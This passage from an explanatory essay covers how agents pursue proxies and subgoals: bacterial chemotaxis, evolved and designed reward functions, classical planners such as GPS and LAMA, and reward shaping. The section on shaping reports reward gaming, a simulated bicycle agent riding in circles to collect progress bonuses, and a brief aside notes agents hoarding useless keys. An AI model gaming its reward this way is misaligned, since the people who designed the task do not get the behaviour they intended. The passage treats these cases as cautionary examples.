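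Much of this picture comes from Howard Berg and Douglas Brown, who in 1972 tracked single cells in three dimensions with an automatic tracking microscope. In one track, which Lecuit reprints in *Cellular Motility*, a normal cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds, the longest lasting 3.57 seconds, at an average speed of 21.2 micrometres per second. The chance that a run would end in the next instant stayed the same however long it had already lasted, so in unchanging surroundings a cell tumbles at random. From 1,166 changes of direction, Berg and Brown also found that new runs tended to lean toward the old direction. A mutant incapable of chemotaxis could swim but lacked the rule for when to tumble. It swam at 31.3 micrometres per second, faster than the normal cell, and made one unbroken run for all 7.2 seconds of its track.

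### How much a cell learns and how fast it climbs

Measuring how good the rule is requires some standard of comparison. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, worked out how fast any swimmer of this kind could climb a gradient with a given amount of information. They measure information in bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. In shallow gradients, the limit is

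drift speed ÷ swimming speed ≤ F × √(0.693 × I ÷ 12D)

I is the information the cell gets about whether conditions are improving, in bits per second. D measures how quickly random collisions turn the cell. F depends on how the cell runs and tumbles, and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information to double its top climbing speed. Telling before each decision whether the concentration is rising or falling would take about one bit per second, but the limit allows a cell to climb at 6 percent of its swimming speed with only a hundredth of that.

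To measure how much information cells get, the group held hundreds of cells still, changed the attractant concentration around them in small steps, and recorded the activity of the enzyme that relays the receptors' signal toward the motors. They also recorded how much this activity fluctuates when the concentration is constant. Separately, they tracked swimming cells in gradients of different steepness.

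In a gradient where the concentration rises by 22 percent over a millimetre, Mattingly and colleagues found that a typical cell gets about 0.009 bits of information per second, or one bit every two minutes, during which it makes roughly a hundred runs. It climbs at 0.86 micrometres per second, just under 4 percent of its swimming speed. With that much information, the fastest it could climb is just under 6 percent of its swimming speed. Across all the gradients, cells reached 66 percent of the limit, give or take 5 percentage points.

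Much the same group then investigated why the cells get so little information. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2025), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues found that in shallow gradients, the cell's internal signal carries at most about 1.4 percent of the information in the arriving attractant molecules. Random fluctuations inside the cell obscure the rest. This contradicts a view widely held among biophysicists since a classic 1977 paper by Berg and Purcell, that the cell's senses are about as good as physics permits and are limited by the random arrival of molecules. The 66 percent figure still holds, because it measures how well cells use the information they have.

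A *Nature Physics* commentary on this finding is titled *Bacteria may not be good at chemotaxis* (2026). Endres (2026) argues in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* that this conclusion confuses information with performance. A cell that runs and tumbles never estimates the direction of the food, so noise affects only the length of its runs. If a run up the gradient should last 1.2 seconds and noise makes one run last 0.9 seconds and another 1.5, the average is still 1.2. Larger cells, such as the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, seem to compare concentrations across their bodies and then head in the direction they estimate. Errors to the left and right both slow their progress, so the errors don't cancel, and their measured accuracy depends on the signal-to-noise ratio.

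Endres derives the cancellation for shallow gradients and simple kinds of noise, and within those limits it explains how such an imprecise sensor can give steady progress. Better information could still help, because a cell with a quieter signal could respond more strongly to real improvements. Simulations by Mattingly and colleagues support their prediction that such a cell would climb much faster. *E. coli* seems to have a rule that takes few resources and is hard to disrupt, but is much slower than the fastest possible.

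### Organisms execute adaptations

Even without noise, the rule can miss useful food and lead bacteria toward molecules they cannot use. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler tested mutant bacteria that lacked all three enzymes needed to use the sugar galactose. They still swam strongly toward it, as the pages of his paper reprinted by Lecuit show. Normal cells readily burn pyruvate for energy but are not attracted to it. Adler's results show that bacteria detect certain molecules directly, whether or not they can use them, rather than sensing the energy they get from food, as many biologists had thought.

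Attractants are therefore a proxy for survival and reproduction. Over evolutionary time, cells that swam toward galactose usually got energy from it, which helped them leave more descendants. The mutants inherited the rule but get no energy from galactose, and they have no mechanism for detecting this.

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that we should think of an organism as executing adaptations, which are traits that selection preserved because they helped its ancestors reproduce. It does not calculate which action would maximize its fitness, or reproductive success. Yudkowsky popularized the idea in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, using taste as an example. People like sugar and fat because these were scarce and valuable to their ancestors. Taste buds have not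 changed since, so people still want both where they are plentiful enough to do harm, even when they know about the harm and why they have the desire.

Researchers can test the claim by offering animals the proxy without the benefit it used to bring. The psychologists Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby did this in 1950 with saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no calories. Hungry rats learned to do things that earned them saccharin-sweetened water, such as turning to the correct side of a T-shaped maze, even though the drink did not relieve their hunger. If the rats had been working for calories, the drink should have been worthless to them.

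An inborn liking for sweetness explains the result better than the leading theory of motivation at the time did. As Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the psychologist Clark Hull held that animals act to relieve bodily needs such as hunger, thirst and pain, and that anything else becomes rewarding only by association with that relief. On this theory, the rats could have learned to like sweetness because sweet foods had fed them in the past. But a reward learned in this way normally fades unless the animal keeps experiencing it together with the relief, and animals show taste preferences from early infancy.

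Curiosity gives similar evidence. Singh and colleagues recount experiments in which hungry rats preferred exploring a new space to eating, rats crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar places, and monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Even sex, which is far closer to reproduction than play is, only predicts evolutionary success and can occur without it, as when people use contraception.

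A rat's drives are more elaborate than the bacterium's rule. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield) reviews theories in which animals keep track of their current internal state and a desired one. Hunger would be a gap the animal measures between the energy it has and the energy it should have. But this gap is in the animal's body, and the theories don't require the rat to represent its number of descendants.

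### Why selection would make a means rewarding

Selection has made animals want sweetness, water or a look out of the window for their own sake, even though only descendants count, because these wants help them learn before they have offspring. An animal that wanted only descendants, and had to learn everything else, would be rewarded only at the birth of each offspring. While young, it would learn nothing from its successes and failures at finding food, because neither would change its reward. Most such animals would die before they learned anything useful, whereas a reward for eating would give them feedback every day.

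Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an animal that already understood how the world works would do better to maximize only its expected number of descendants than to care about eating and sex as well. An animal without that understanding benefits from valuing these intermediate steps directly.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show the environment handing rewards to the agent. In an animal, however, the brain itself generates the reward signal, so selection can shape what triggers it. Their definition therefore keeps two quantities apart. A fitness function F gives a score to a whole life, and a reward function r sets the rewards the agent learns from. The optimal reward function is

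r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

where h is the history of one life, and the average covers many lives in many environments. The agent learns only from r and never sees F. Since r is free to copy F, the best choice of r can never do worse than a direct copy. The question is whether it can do better.

Singh, Lewis and Barto simulated an agent on a 6-by-6 grid that barriers divide into four rooms. Food is in one randomly chosen corner and water is in another, and both stay there for the agent's life of 75,000 steps. The agent can move, eat or drink. Eating relieves its hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds none, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

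The agent learns by keeping a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. Its reward depends only on whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 ways of assigning rewards to the four combinations, and this one produced the most fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

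A reward function that copied fitness would have the same number in both columns. The best one gives a hungry agent 0.04 less reward at each step if it is also thirsty. (The difference is reversed for an agent that isn't hungry, but this happens too rarely to matter much.) Every reward function that beat the best copy of fitness included some penalty for thirst while hungry. The agent can eat only after drinking and then crossing the grid, so an agent rewarded only for eating has to learn the value of water by working backwards from the food. With the thirst penalty, the agent's reward rises as soon as it drinks, so it can learn immediately that drinking was a good move.

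Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties around it beat the fitness copies. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but they made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little. Similarly, the agent in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example stayed at an intermediate step because the step itself was rewarded.

Singh, Lewis and Barto chose the grid, the rules and the kinds of reward to consider, and they searched exhaustively instead of simulating generations of selection. So the experiment isn't evidence of how thirst evolved in real animals, but it does show that selection for eating alone can favour an agent that also cares about water. It also shows a division of labour between evolution and learning. Water helps in all of these worlds, so its value belongs in the reward function, but its location changes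 from one life to the next, so each agent has to learn where it is.

### Inner rewards make up for an agent's limits

In a second experiment, the food was inside two boxes, and the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that half could increase its fitness. Yet the best of 54,000 reward functions encouraged it to open boxes from the start. A hungry agent received −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box reduced the penalty even when there was no food. The agent spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, which an observer might have called play. When food appeared, it began eating at close to its full rate, while an agent with the best reward function that simply copied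 fitness still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

The third experiment had the most striking results. Singh and colleagues put a simulated bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird cannot see it without going there. The bird plans its moves using a model of the world that it builds from experience. But the model bases its predictions only on what the bird senses now, so it cannot take into account which corridors the bird has just checked, and it keeps predicting food where the bird has found it before. The table gives the average number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps.

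| What the bird's reward depends on | Worms eaten |
| --- | --- |
| Eating only, as fitness does | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus actions it hasn't taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird that was rewarded only for eating followed its plans into a corner and usually stayed there. Moving at random worked better, because a random walk at least leaves the corridor. The best bird had the same faulty model as the first, but it was also rewarded for novelty, so it kept going to places it hadn't tried lately. Its reward gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. It still needed some weight on eating, because otherwise it would have had little reason to eat a worm when it found one.

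In both experiments the inner reward makes up for something the agent lacks. The box-opening agent has too little time to learn. Singh and colleagues note that with a long enough life in a stable world, an agent like it could learn the best behaviour from fitness alone. The bird can't remember where it has been. More time would not help it, and neither would a bonus that left the best policy unchanged, because the policy that is best under its faulty model keeps it trapped.

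In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that, in general, a reward that differs from the real objective helps because the agent is bounded, meaning that it has limited time, memory or ability to plan. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) concludes that engineers can do better by giving a limited agent goals that differ from their own. The paper also presents a method for adjusting those goals gradually during the agent's life, so nobody has to try thousands of reward functions in advance.

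This account also implies that the same inner reward can be good for one agent and bad for another. If the bird could remember which corridors it had checked, a strong taste for novelty would distract it. An animal cannot rewrite its inborn rewards when its circumstances change, so it may keep pursuing something that no longer helps, as some trained AI agents keep collecting keys they have no use for. Sweetness is a good guide for an animal that can't measure calories and lives where sweet things are nourishing. Saccharin is sweet but not nourishing, and the animal is still driven to eat it.

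### Whether a bacterium values anything

A natural objection is that a bacterium doesn't value food or anything else. When attractant binds to its receptors, an enzyme becomes less active and the flagella turn counterclockwise for longer. In his simulation, Berg calls the quantity that sets the chance of tumbling "happiness", but it is only a number computed from recent concentrations. On this view, the cell reaches the food because of its chemistry, just as a stone reaches the bottom of a hill because of gravity, and the cell has no valued state to fall short of.

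The objection is right about what is inside the cell, but a standard of success can also come from outside it. The agents on the grid have no access to the fitness function, yet it still makes sense to say that one did better than another. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) separates the function that an artificial agent maximizes from an "intention function", which measures how well each state matches what the agent's designers wanted. Researchers who score bacteria by their speed up a gradient also apply an outside standard, since no cell keeps track of its average speed.

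Chemotaxis differs from a stone rolling downhill because natural selection produced it. Cells control their tumbling today because ancestors that did so left more descendants. This history gives us a reason to say that chemotaxis is for finding food and that it malfunctions in the mutants that never tumble. We have no similar reason to say that a stone malfunctions when it gets stuck halfway down.

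When we attribute values to a bacterium from outside, the facts may fit several attributions. We could say that the valued state is a high concentration of attractant, a good supply of energy, or many descendants. Adler's mutants succeed by the first standard when they reach the galactose but fail by the second, because they cannot use it. We therefore have to specify the standard when we claim that a bacterium's rule works well. A fitness function records which variants multiplied, and calling it a value is a convenient way of speaking, since selection has no preferences.

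A rat may well enjoy saccharin, and if it does, the drink gives it something it values without helping it survive. Whether drinking it brings the world closer to what is valued then depends on whether we use the rat's own values or the ones we attribute to evolution.

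## The General Problem Solver and its successors: subgoals computed from the difference

It is debatable whether a bacterium values anything, but the question is easier for a planning program, because the program stores a description of the state it has to reach. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work in 1957 on one of the earliest planning programs, the General Problem Solver (GPS). Its users gave it a goal and a table of what each available action changes, and it worked out subgoals by comparing the current state with the goal. GPS therefore had a procedure for finding a missing means. Means-end coherence gave the woman bound for Alaska no such procedure, though she could tell that her plan lacked a means.

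### Means-ends analysis

A problem in GPS consists of objects and operators. An object is a state of affairs, such as a chess position or a logical formula. An operator turns one object into another, as a legal move or a rule of inference does. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959) explain the method in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* with the example of a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between the parent's current situation and the goal is distance, which a car can reduce. The car needs a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and the parent can telephone the shop to say that one is needed.

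This is means-ends analysis, and GPS carries it out in a loop:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick the most important difference.
2. Look up an operator that reduces this difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions don't hold yet, make them a new subgoal and return to step 1 for that subgoal.
4. Apply the operator and compare the result with the goal again.

The programmers rank the differences in importance by how hard they are to remove. Removing a hard difference is worthwhile even if that creates a few easy ones. The table and the ranking are the instrumental principle here, and GPS stores both explicitly. Neither refers to a particular goal, so GPS can use them for any problem in the same subject.

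In one example, GPS has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". It finds that R is on the wrong side and applies a rule that swaps the two sides of an "and". Next it finds an "if ... then" where the goal has an "or". The first rule in its table for changing connectives applies only to expressions that already contain "or", so GPS would have to introduce an "or" before it could use the rule. It rejects this subgoal as no easier than the one it came from, which keeps it from looping. The next rule rewrites "if not P then Q" as "P or Q", and one more swap finishes the proof.

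With a different table, the same program proved that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x = 1, using 33 goals and subgoals. A student would convert everything to sines and cosines straight away. GPS did roughly that, but less directly, because nobody had given it the shortcut. Newell and colleagues expected that a program would have to learn such shortcuts separately for each subject.

### The Tower of Hanoi

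The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the left peg to the right one, one disc at a time, without placing a disc on a smaller one. *Models of Problem Solving* (Goldwater, 2010) gives rules for solving it by means-ends analysis. The program treats the largest disc that is out of place as the most important difference from the goal. If it cannot move that disc yet, it sets a subgoal of moving the largest disc in the way. It keeps its goals in a stack, works on the newest first, and removes each goal after achieving it.

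With three discs, the program makes these moves:

| Goals in the stack, newest last | Move |
| --- | --- |
| Large to right; medium to middle; small to right | Small to right |
| Large to right; medium to middle | Medium to middle |
| Large to right; small to middle | Small to middle |
| Large to right | Large to right |
| Medium to right; small to left | Small to left |
| Medium to right | Medium to right |
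| Small to right | Small to right |

Seven moves is the fewest possible. After the second move, the small disc is on the right peg, where the large disc has to go, so the program adds a subgoal to move the small disc out of the way.

The program succeeds because it ranks the differences well. If it instead counted the discs on the right peg and rejected any move that lowered the count, it would never solve the puzzle. The large disc can move to the right peg only when that peg is empty and both other discs are on the middle peg. Getting them both there requires first moving one of them to the right peg, and the rule would then prevent that disc from leaving.

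People don't always begin with means-ends analysis either. Goldwater describes a 1979 study by Anzai and Simon of one person who solved a five-disc tower four times. On her first attempt, she mostly avoided undoing moves and moving the same disc twice in a row. By the third, she was setting subgoals for particular discs, and by the fourth, for whole stacks. She may not have known at first which differences mattered or which moves would remove them.

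### Why subgoals reduce search

As the example of the twenty-step plan showed, a subgoal halfway along can shrink a search enormously. In general, if there are b actions to choose from at each step and the solution is d steps long, a blind search may have to try about b^d sequences. With k evenly spaced subgoals, the last of which is the goal itself, the total cost falls to about k × b^(d/k). With three actions, twelve steps and three subgoals:

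Blind search: 3^12 = 531,441

With subgoals: 3 × 3^4 = 243

The subgoals reduce the search by a factor of 2,187, but only if they are well chosen. If they divide the twelve steps into stretches of one, one and ten, the planner must search 3 + 3 + 59,049 = 59,055 sequences, which is about a ninth as many as in blind search. Subgoals can also lengthen the plan. If each stretch were eleven steps long instead of four, the three searches would cover 3 × 3^11 = 531,441 sequences, exactly as many as the blind search, and the plan would have 33 steps. The planner must also be able to reach each subgoal without undoing the earlier ones, and to find the subgoals with little computation.

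A planner can still try many bad subgoals and do less work than blind search, as long as it detects each mistake. Searching a four-step stretch involves only 81 sequences, so in this example the planner could waste more than 6,500 such searches before losing its advantage. The formula can also overstate the work blind search requires when many sequences lead to the same state. The three-disc tower has only 27 legal arrangements, and a program that records the ones it has visited need not explore any of them twice.

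GPS also found subgoals by first solving a simplified version of the problem. In logic, for example, it ignored the connectives and the order of the symbols, then used the steps of the simplified proof as subgoals for the real one. In Newell and colleagues' example, the first plan GPS found this way failed when it put the details back, but the second worked. They concluded that the method was very powerful, even counting the time wasted on failed plans.

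### Subgoals that undo each other

The computer scientist Richard Korf classified sets of subgoals by how they interact, and *Regression Planning Networks* (2019) summarizes his scheme. Subgoals are independent if a planner can achieve them in any order, like hanging pictures in different rooms. They are serializable if the planner can achieve them in some fixed order without undoing any along the way. Putting on a sock and a shoe is serializable because the sock can stay on while the shoe goes on, whereas a shoe put on first would have to come off again. Subgoals are non-serializable if no such order exists. In intermediate cases, the planner has to achieve some of the subgoals together but can take the resulting groups one at a time.

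The discs in the Tower of Hanoi are serializable if the planner starts with the largest. But *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that even when subgoals are serializable, the length of the solution can grow exponentially with the number of subgoals. In the Tower of Hanoi, three discs take 7 moves and ten discs take 1,023.

The best-known example of interference is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who worked on such problems in the early 1970s with a program called HACKER. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The planner has to build a tower and has two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C". It can move a block only if nothing is on top of that block.

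Suppose the planner starts with "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again so that it can put B on C. It finishes after five moves. Starting with "B on C" takes seven. The planner can put B on C immediately, but A is then underneath both of them. It has to take B and C off, put A on B, take A off again, put B on C, and put A back on B.

The shortest plan has three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The planner starts on "A on B" by clearing A, puts B on C, and then returns to finish "A on B". HACKER planned as if its subgoals were independent, then tried to repair the plan when they interfered. Several later planners reordered the steps for different subgoals instead.

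Korf (1985) argues in *Macro-Operators* that the trouble comes from the choice of subgoals rather than from the blocks. If the planner adds the subgoal "C on the table", it can achieve all three subgoals in order from the bottom of the tower up, and even GPS could solve the problem.

Planners can also work out an order themselves. One way is to check whether achieving one goal now would force the planner to undo it later to achieve another. A planner that achieved "A on B" first would have to undo it, because B cannot move while A is on top of it, so "B on C" should come first. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (2011) describes an approximate method that finds suitable orders in block-stacking problems with almost no computation. The order isn't enough here, since the planner that started with "B on C" needed seven moves. A planner also has to know to take C off A first.

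Rubik's Cube is harder to fix, because a player who has put some pieces in place generally has to move them again to place the rest. In *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube*, Korf (1982) wrote that every known strategy disturbed earlier subgoals at least temporarily. His program handled this by learning macros, fixed sequences of up to sixteen twists. A macro may scramble finished pieces partway through, but it ends by restoring them and putting one more piece in place. The program took about 15 minutes to fill a table with 238 macros, and could then solve any cube without searching, in about 90 twists on average. The macros made the subgoals serializable, though the solutions were far from the shortest possible.

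### Estimating the distance to the goal

Means-ends analysis needs some measure of how far away the goal is, even if only the number of subgoals left. Later planners usually calculate a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost or number of steps, and explore the most promising states first. Lipovetzky's *Structure and Inference in Classical Planning* describes heuristic search as the dominant approach in classical planning, where the starting state and the exact effects of each action are known.

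Planners often get such an estimate by solving an easier version of the problem in which actions never undo anything. Once a block is clear, for example, it still counts as clear after the planner puts something on it. The number of actions needed in the easier problem is the estimate for the real one. The table compares this estimate with a simple count of unmet subgoals for each of the three possible first moves in the Sussman anomaly.

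| First move | Unmet subgoals | Estimate from the easier problem | Moves really needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C to the table | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A planner that counts unmet subgoals puts B on C, which looks like progress but is the worst of the three moves. A planner that uses the other estimate moves C to the table, which is the correct move. The estimate is too low for putting B on C because it misses that the planner will have to take B off C and put it back.

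Korf's 1985 paper measured how misleading plausible heuristics can be. He used a small Rubik's Cube, with two pieces along each edge, because its 3,674,160 states were few enough for a computer to calculate the true distance from every one of them to the solution. The average distance was 8.76 twists and the longest was 11. He then tried four heuristics:

- the number of pieces in the right position and orientation
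- a score that gave separate credit for position and orientation
- the number of neighbouring pairs that were correct relative to each other
- the total number of twists needed to fix each piece on its own

None of the heuristics helped. For almost every value of every heuristic, the average distance to the solution was within 10 percent of 8.76 twists. The states that looked closest to being solved were further away than average, so a planner following any of these heuristics would spend its time on cubes that only looked nearly solved. Korf also tried them on the full-sized cube, without success.

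Twelve years later, *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (Korf, 1997) made the full-sized cube manageable with a better heuristic. The program stored the exact number of twists needed to solve various groups of pieces. Solving the whole cube takes at least as many twists as solving any group within it, so the program could abandon a line of search as soon as it was certain to be too long. It found the first optimal solutions to randomly scrambled cubes, with a median of 18 twists. One of the failed heuristics had also used distances to subgoals, but it measured the distance for each piece separately and added them up. A single twist moves several pieces at once, and only a table for groups of pieces accounts for how they interfere with each other.

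### Landmarks

A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. In the Sussman anomaly, "nothing is on A" is a landmark because A has to move and cannot do so with another block on top of it. "C is on the table" is also a landmark because C is at the bottom of the finished tower. Landmarks make good subgoals because the planner must achieve them to reach the goal, although it can still pursue them at the wrong time.

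Finding all the landmarks can be as hard as solving the problem itself, so planners use quick tests that find some of them. One test removes every action that could make a fact true, then checks whether the planner could still reach the goal in an easier problem where actions never undo anything. If it couldn't, the fact must be a landmark. For example, if no action can clear A, the planner cannot move A even in the easier problem, so the test finds "nothing is on A". It misses "C is on the table" because the planner can put C on B instead, and in the easier problem B still counts as clear because it was clear at the start.

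The planner then works out an order. It has to clear A before putting A on B, and it should put B on C before putting A on B, since otherwise it would have to take A off again. If it clears A by moving C to the table, this order gives the three-move plan that the planner with only two subgoals failed to find.

LAMA, a planner built by Silvia Richter and Matthias Westphal, counts the landmarks it has still to reach, including any it will need again, and uses the total as a heuristic instead of simply achieving landmarks one after another. It alternates between this heuristic and an estimate from the easier problem in which actions undo nothing. If one heuristic underrates a good state, LAMA may still explore it because of the other. After finding a plan, it keeps looking for better ones.

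LAMA won the main competition for planners that need not find an optimal plan at the 2008 International Planning Competition, and an updated version won in 2011. One entrant in 2023 still used a standard version of LAMA as the last of its searches. Richter and Westphal reported in 2010 that landmarks improved the planner's overall performance. Including action costs in the heuristics did not improve it, even though the aim was to find lower-cost plans, and in some kinds of problem a search that ignored costs solved far more cases. A heuristic that follows the planner's objective more closely can therefore guide the search less well.

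### Subgoals and goal gradients in video games

Classical planners start with a correct description of what every action does. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, EMPA, that has to learn this for itself. EMPA plays simple video games, works out the rules by observing what happens when objects touch, and plans by simulating the game under the rules it estimates to be most likely.

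Planning is hard for EMPA mainly because many games give no reward until the player has done several things in the right order. In the game Bait, for instance, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key that opens the exit. EMPA therefore scores each state it imagines by adding three terms. The goal term is effectively infinity for a win and minus infinity for a loss. The subgoal term rewards partial progress, such as collecting one of several diamonds. The goal gradient term rewards getting closer to the next subgoal.

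Suppose the player wins by collecting every diamond. If n diamonds remain and the nearest is d squares away, the formulas reduce to

subgoal term = 100 ÷ n

goal gradient term = −d ÷ n²

With four diamonds left and the nearest eight squares away, the total is 25 − 0.5 = 24.5. It rises to about 24.9 when the player is one square away, and to about 32.3 after the player collects the diamond, even if the next one is nine squares away. The goal gradient guides the search between diamonds, and the subgoal term is large enough that the agent doesn't avoid collecting one just because the next is far off. EMPA works out the relevant subgoals and distances from the rules it has learned, so nobody has to design them separately for each game.

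EMPA also ignores imagined states that contain nothing new compared with those it has already considered. This pruning method comes from Lipovetzky and Geffner's *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*. They found that many standard planning problems can be solved quickly this way if the goal is a single fact, and that the same search can split a larger goal into subgoals.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, measuring how many levels each player completed and how few steps it took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 games. Double DQN, a neural network agent that learns by trial and error, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In Bait, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to finish the first two and never finished the rest. Tsividis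 and colleagues stress that they don't regard Double DQN as a serious rival account of human learning, because it starts without the knowledge that people bring to a new game.

They then tested the planner without subgoals, without goal gradients, without either, without pruning, and without all three. In every case, EMPA failed to complete even one level of some games, and it failed on more games when several parts were missing. Most of the games it struggled with required reaching several subgoals in a particular order before any reward. Removing the subgoals also changed when the planner could stop searching, because in one of its modes it stops as soon as it finds a way to reach a subgoal. The experiment therefore tests what subgoals contribute to the planner as a whole, not just the effect of the extra term in the score.

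EMPA's success is less surprising because it received a list of objects and their positions rather than a picture of the screen, and because its hypotheses about the rules were in the same programming language as the games. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work as well in a world that fit the agent's hypotheses less closely. If EMPA learned the wrong rule about what removes diamonds, it would calculate its subgoals and goal gradients from that rule and could head for the wrong object.

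### Classical planning in 2025 and 2026

Classical planners are still in use in 2026, sometimes as part of a larger agent. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with Fast Downward, the planning system on which LAMA was built. The agent lives in a simulated home and has numerical weights for seven values, such as achievement, pleasure and keeping the home in order, but no assigned task. The language model proposes subgoals that should serve these values, then criticizes and improves the list in response to a second prompt. Fast Downward then finds the actions that achieve each subgoal.

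GPS derived its subgoals from a goal that its programmers supplied. Here the language model chooses which subgoals to pursue, and the planner derives only the steps. The language model might set a full cup as a subgoal, and the planner would derive the step of turning on the tap. Zhang and colleagues divide the work this way because language models often propose actions that are impossible in the situation. Language models are improving quickly, so this reason may weaken, but the planner will still check every step against the stated rules.

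Zhang and colleagues treat a failure to find a plan as proof that the agent cannot reach the subgoal from its current state. This is right only if the planner has searched every possibility, rather than run out of time, and its description of the home is accurate. When planning fails, the language model tries to identify the cause, such as a subgoal that puts an object "on" a cupboard instead of "in" it, and tries again.

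The planner cannot evaluate whether a subgoal is worth achieving. Given the subgoal "the agent is at the table", it would produce a good plan for walking there even if the agent had no reason to go. Zhang and colleagues therefore forbid the language model from setting subgoals about the agent's location and instruct it to choose lasting changes to the home instead.

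## A learning agent rewarded for subgoals

Double DQN, the trial-and-error learner that did so badly at Bait, has no rules from which to calculate subgoals. It learns from reward alone, so when the reward comes only after a long series of correct actions, it must first find that reward by chance and then work out which earlier actions led to it. The Bellman recursion deals with the second problem. Designers often tackle the first by rewarding the agent for subgoals along the way, which can go badly wrong.

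### From a distant reward to local guidance

Consider a corridor with three squares, A, B and C, and a goal just beyond C. The agent can step forward or back. It receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. A discount factor γ of 0.9 means that a reward counts for 0.9 times as much if it comes one step later. The Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of each state in terms of the states the agent can reach from it:

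V(s) = the highest value, over all available actions, of r + γ × V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. If an action has uncertain results, the formula uses their average. The task ends at the goal, so the goal itself has a value of 0, and the other values follow by working backwards:

V(C) = 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

V(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

An agent at B that knows these numbers doesn't have to plan. Stepping forward is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and stepping back is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent steps forward.

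An agent can also learn the values without a map. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state and adjusts it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × best Q in s′ − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest experience. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 1, and the agent walks straight down the corridor several times. On the first trip, only the estimate for the last step changes, from 0 to 1. On the second trip, the estimate for stepping from B to C rises to 0.9, and on the third, the estimate for stepping from A to B rises to 0.81. Because the information moves back one square per trip, the information would take 100 trips to reach the start of a corridor of 100 squares.

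The finished table of values is an implicit instrumental principle, because it guides the agent to the goal without describing the goal. State B never gives any reward, so its 0.9 is purely instrumental value. Using the table also takes little computation, since the agent only compares two numbers. But the table doesn't record why B is worth 0.9, so if someone moves the goal to the other end of the corridor, the agent will keep walking toward the old location until enough unrewarded trips have lowered its estimates.

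### The bicycle that rode in circles

Instead of waiting for an agent to stumble on the reward, a designer can add smaller rewards for progress, which is known as shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their explanation that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward while heading towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

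The designers valued reaching the goal, but the agent learned to circle because that was a good policy under the rewards they gave it. Klassen shows how easily this happens in a world with four places in a row. Each step between neighbouring places earns −1, and stepping from the last place to the goal earns 100. If each step towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, going forward one place and back again earns 2 and then −1, a net reward of 1. An agent that keeps doing this will eventually collect more than the 100 available at the goal.

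### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a kind of bonus in 1999 that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which reflects how promising the state seems. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that for any choice of Φ, the same policies are best with or without the bonus.

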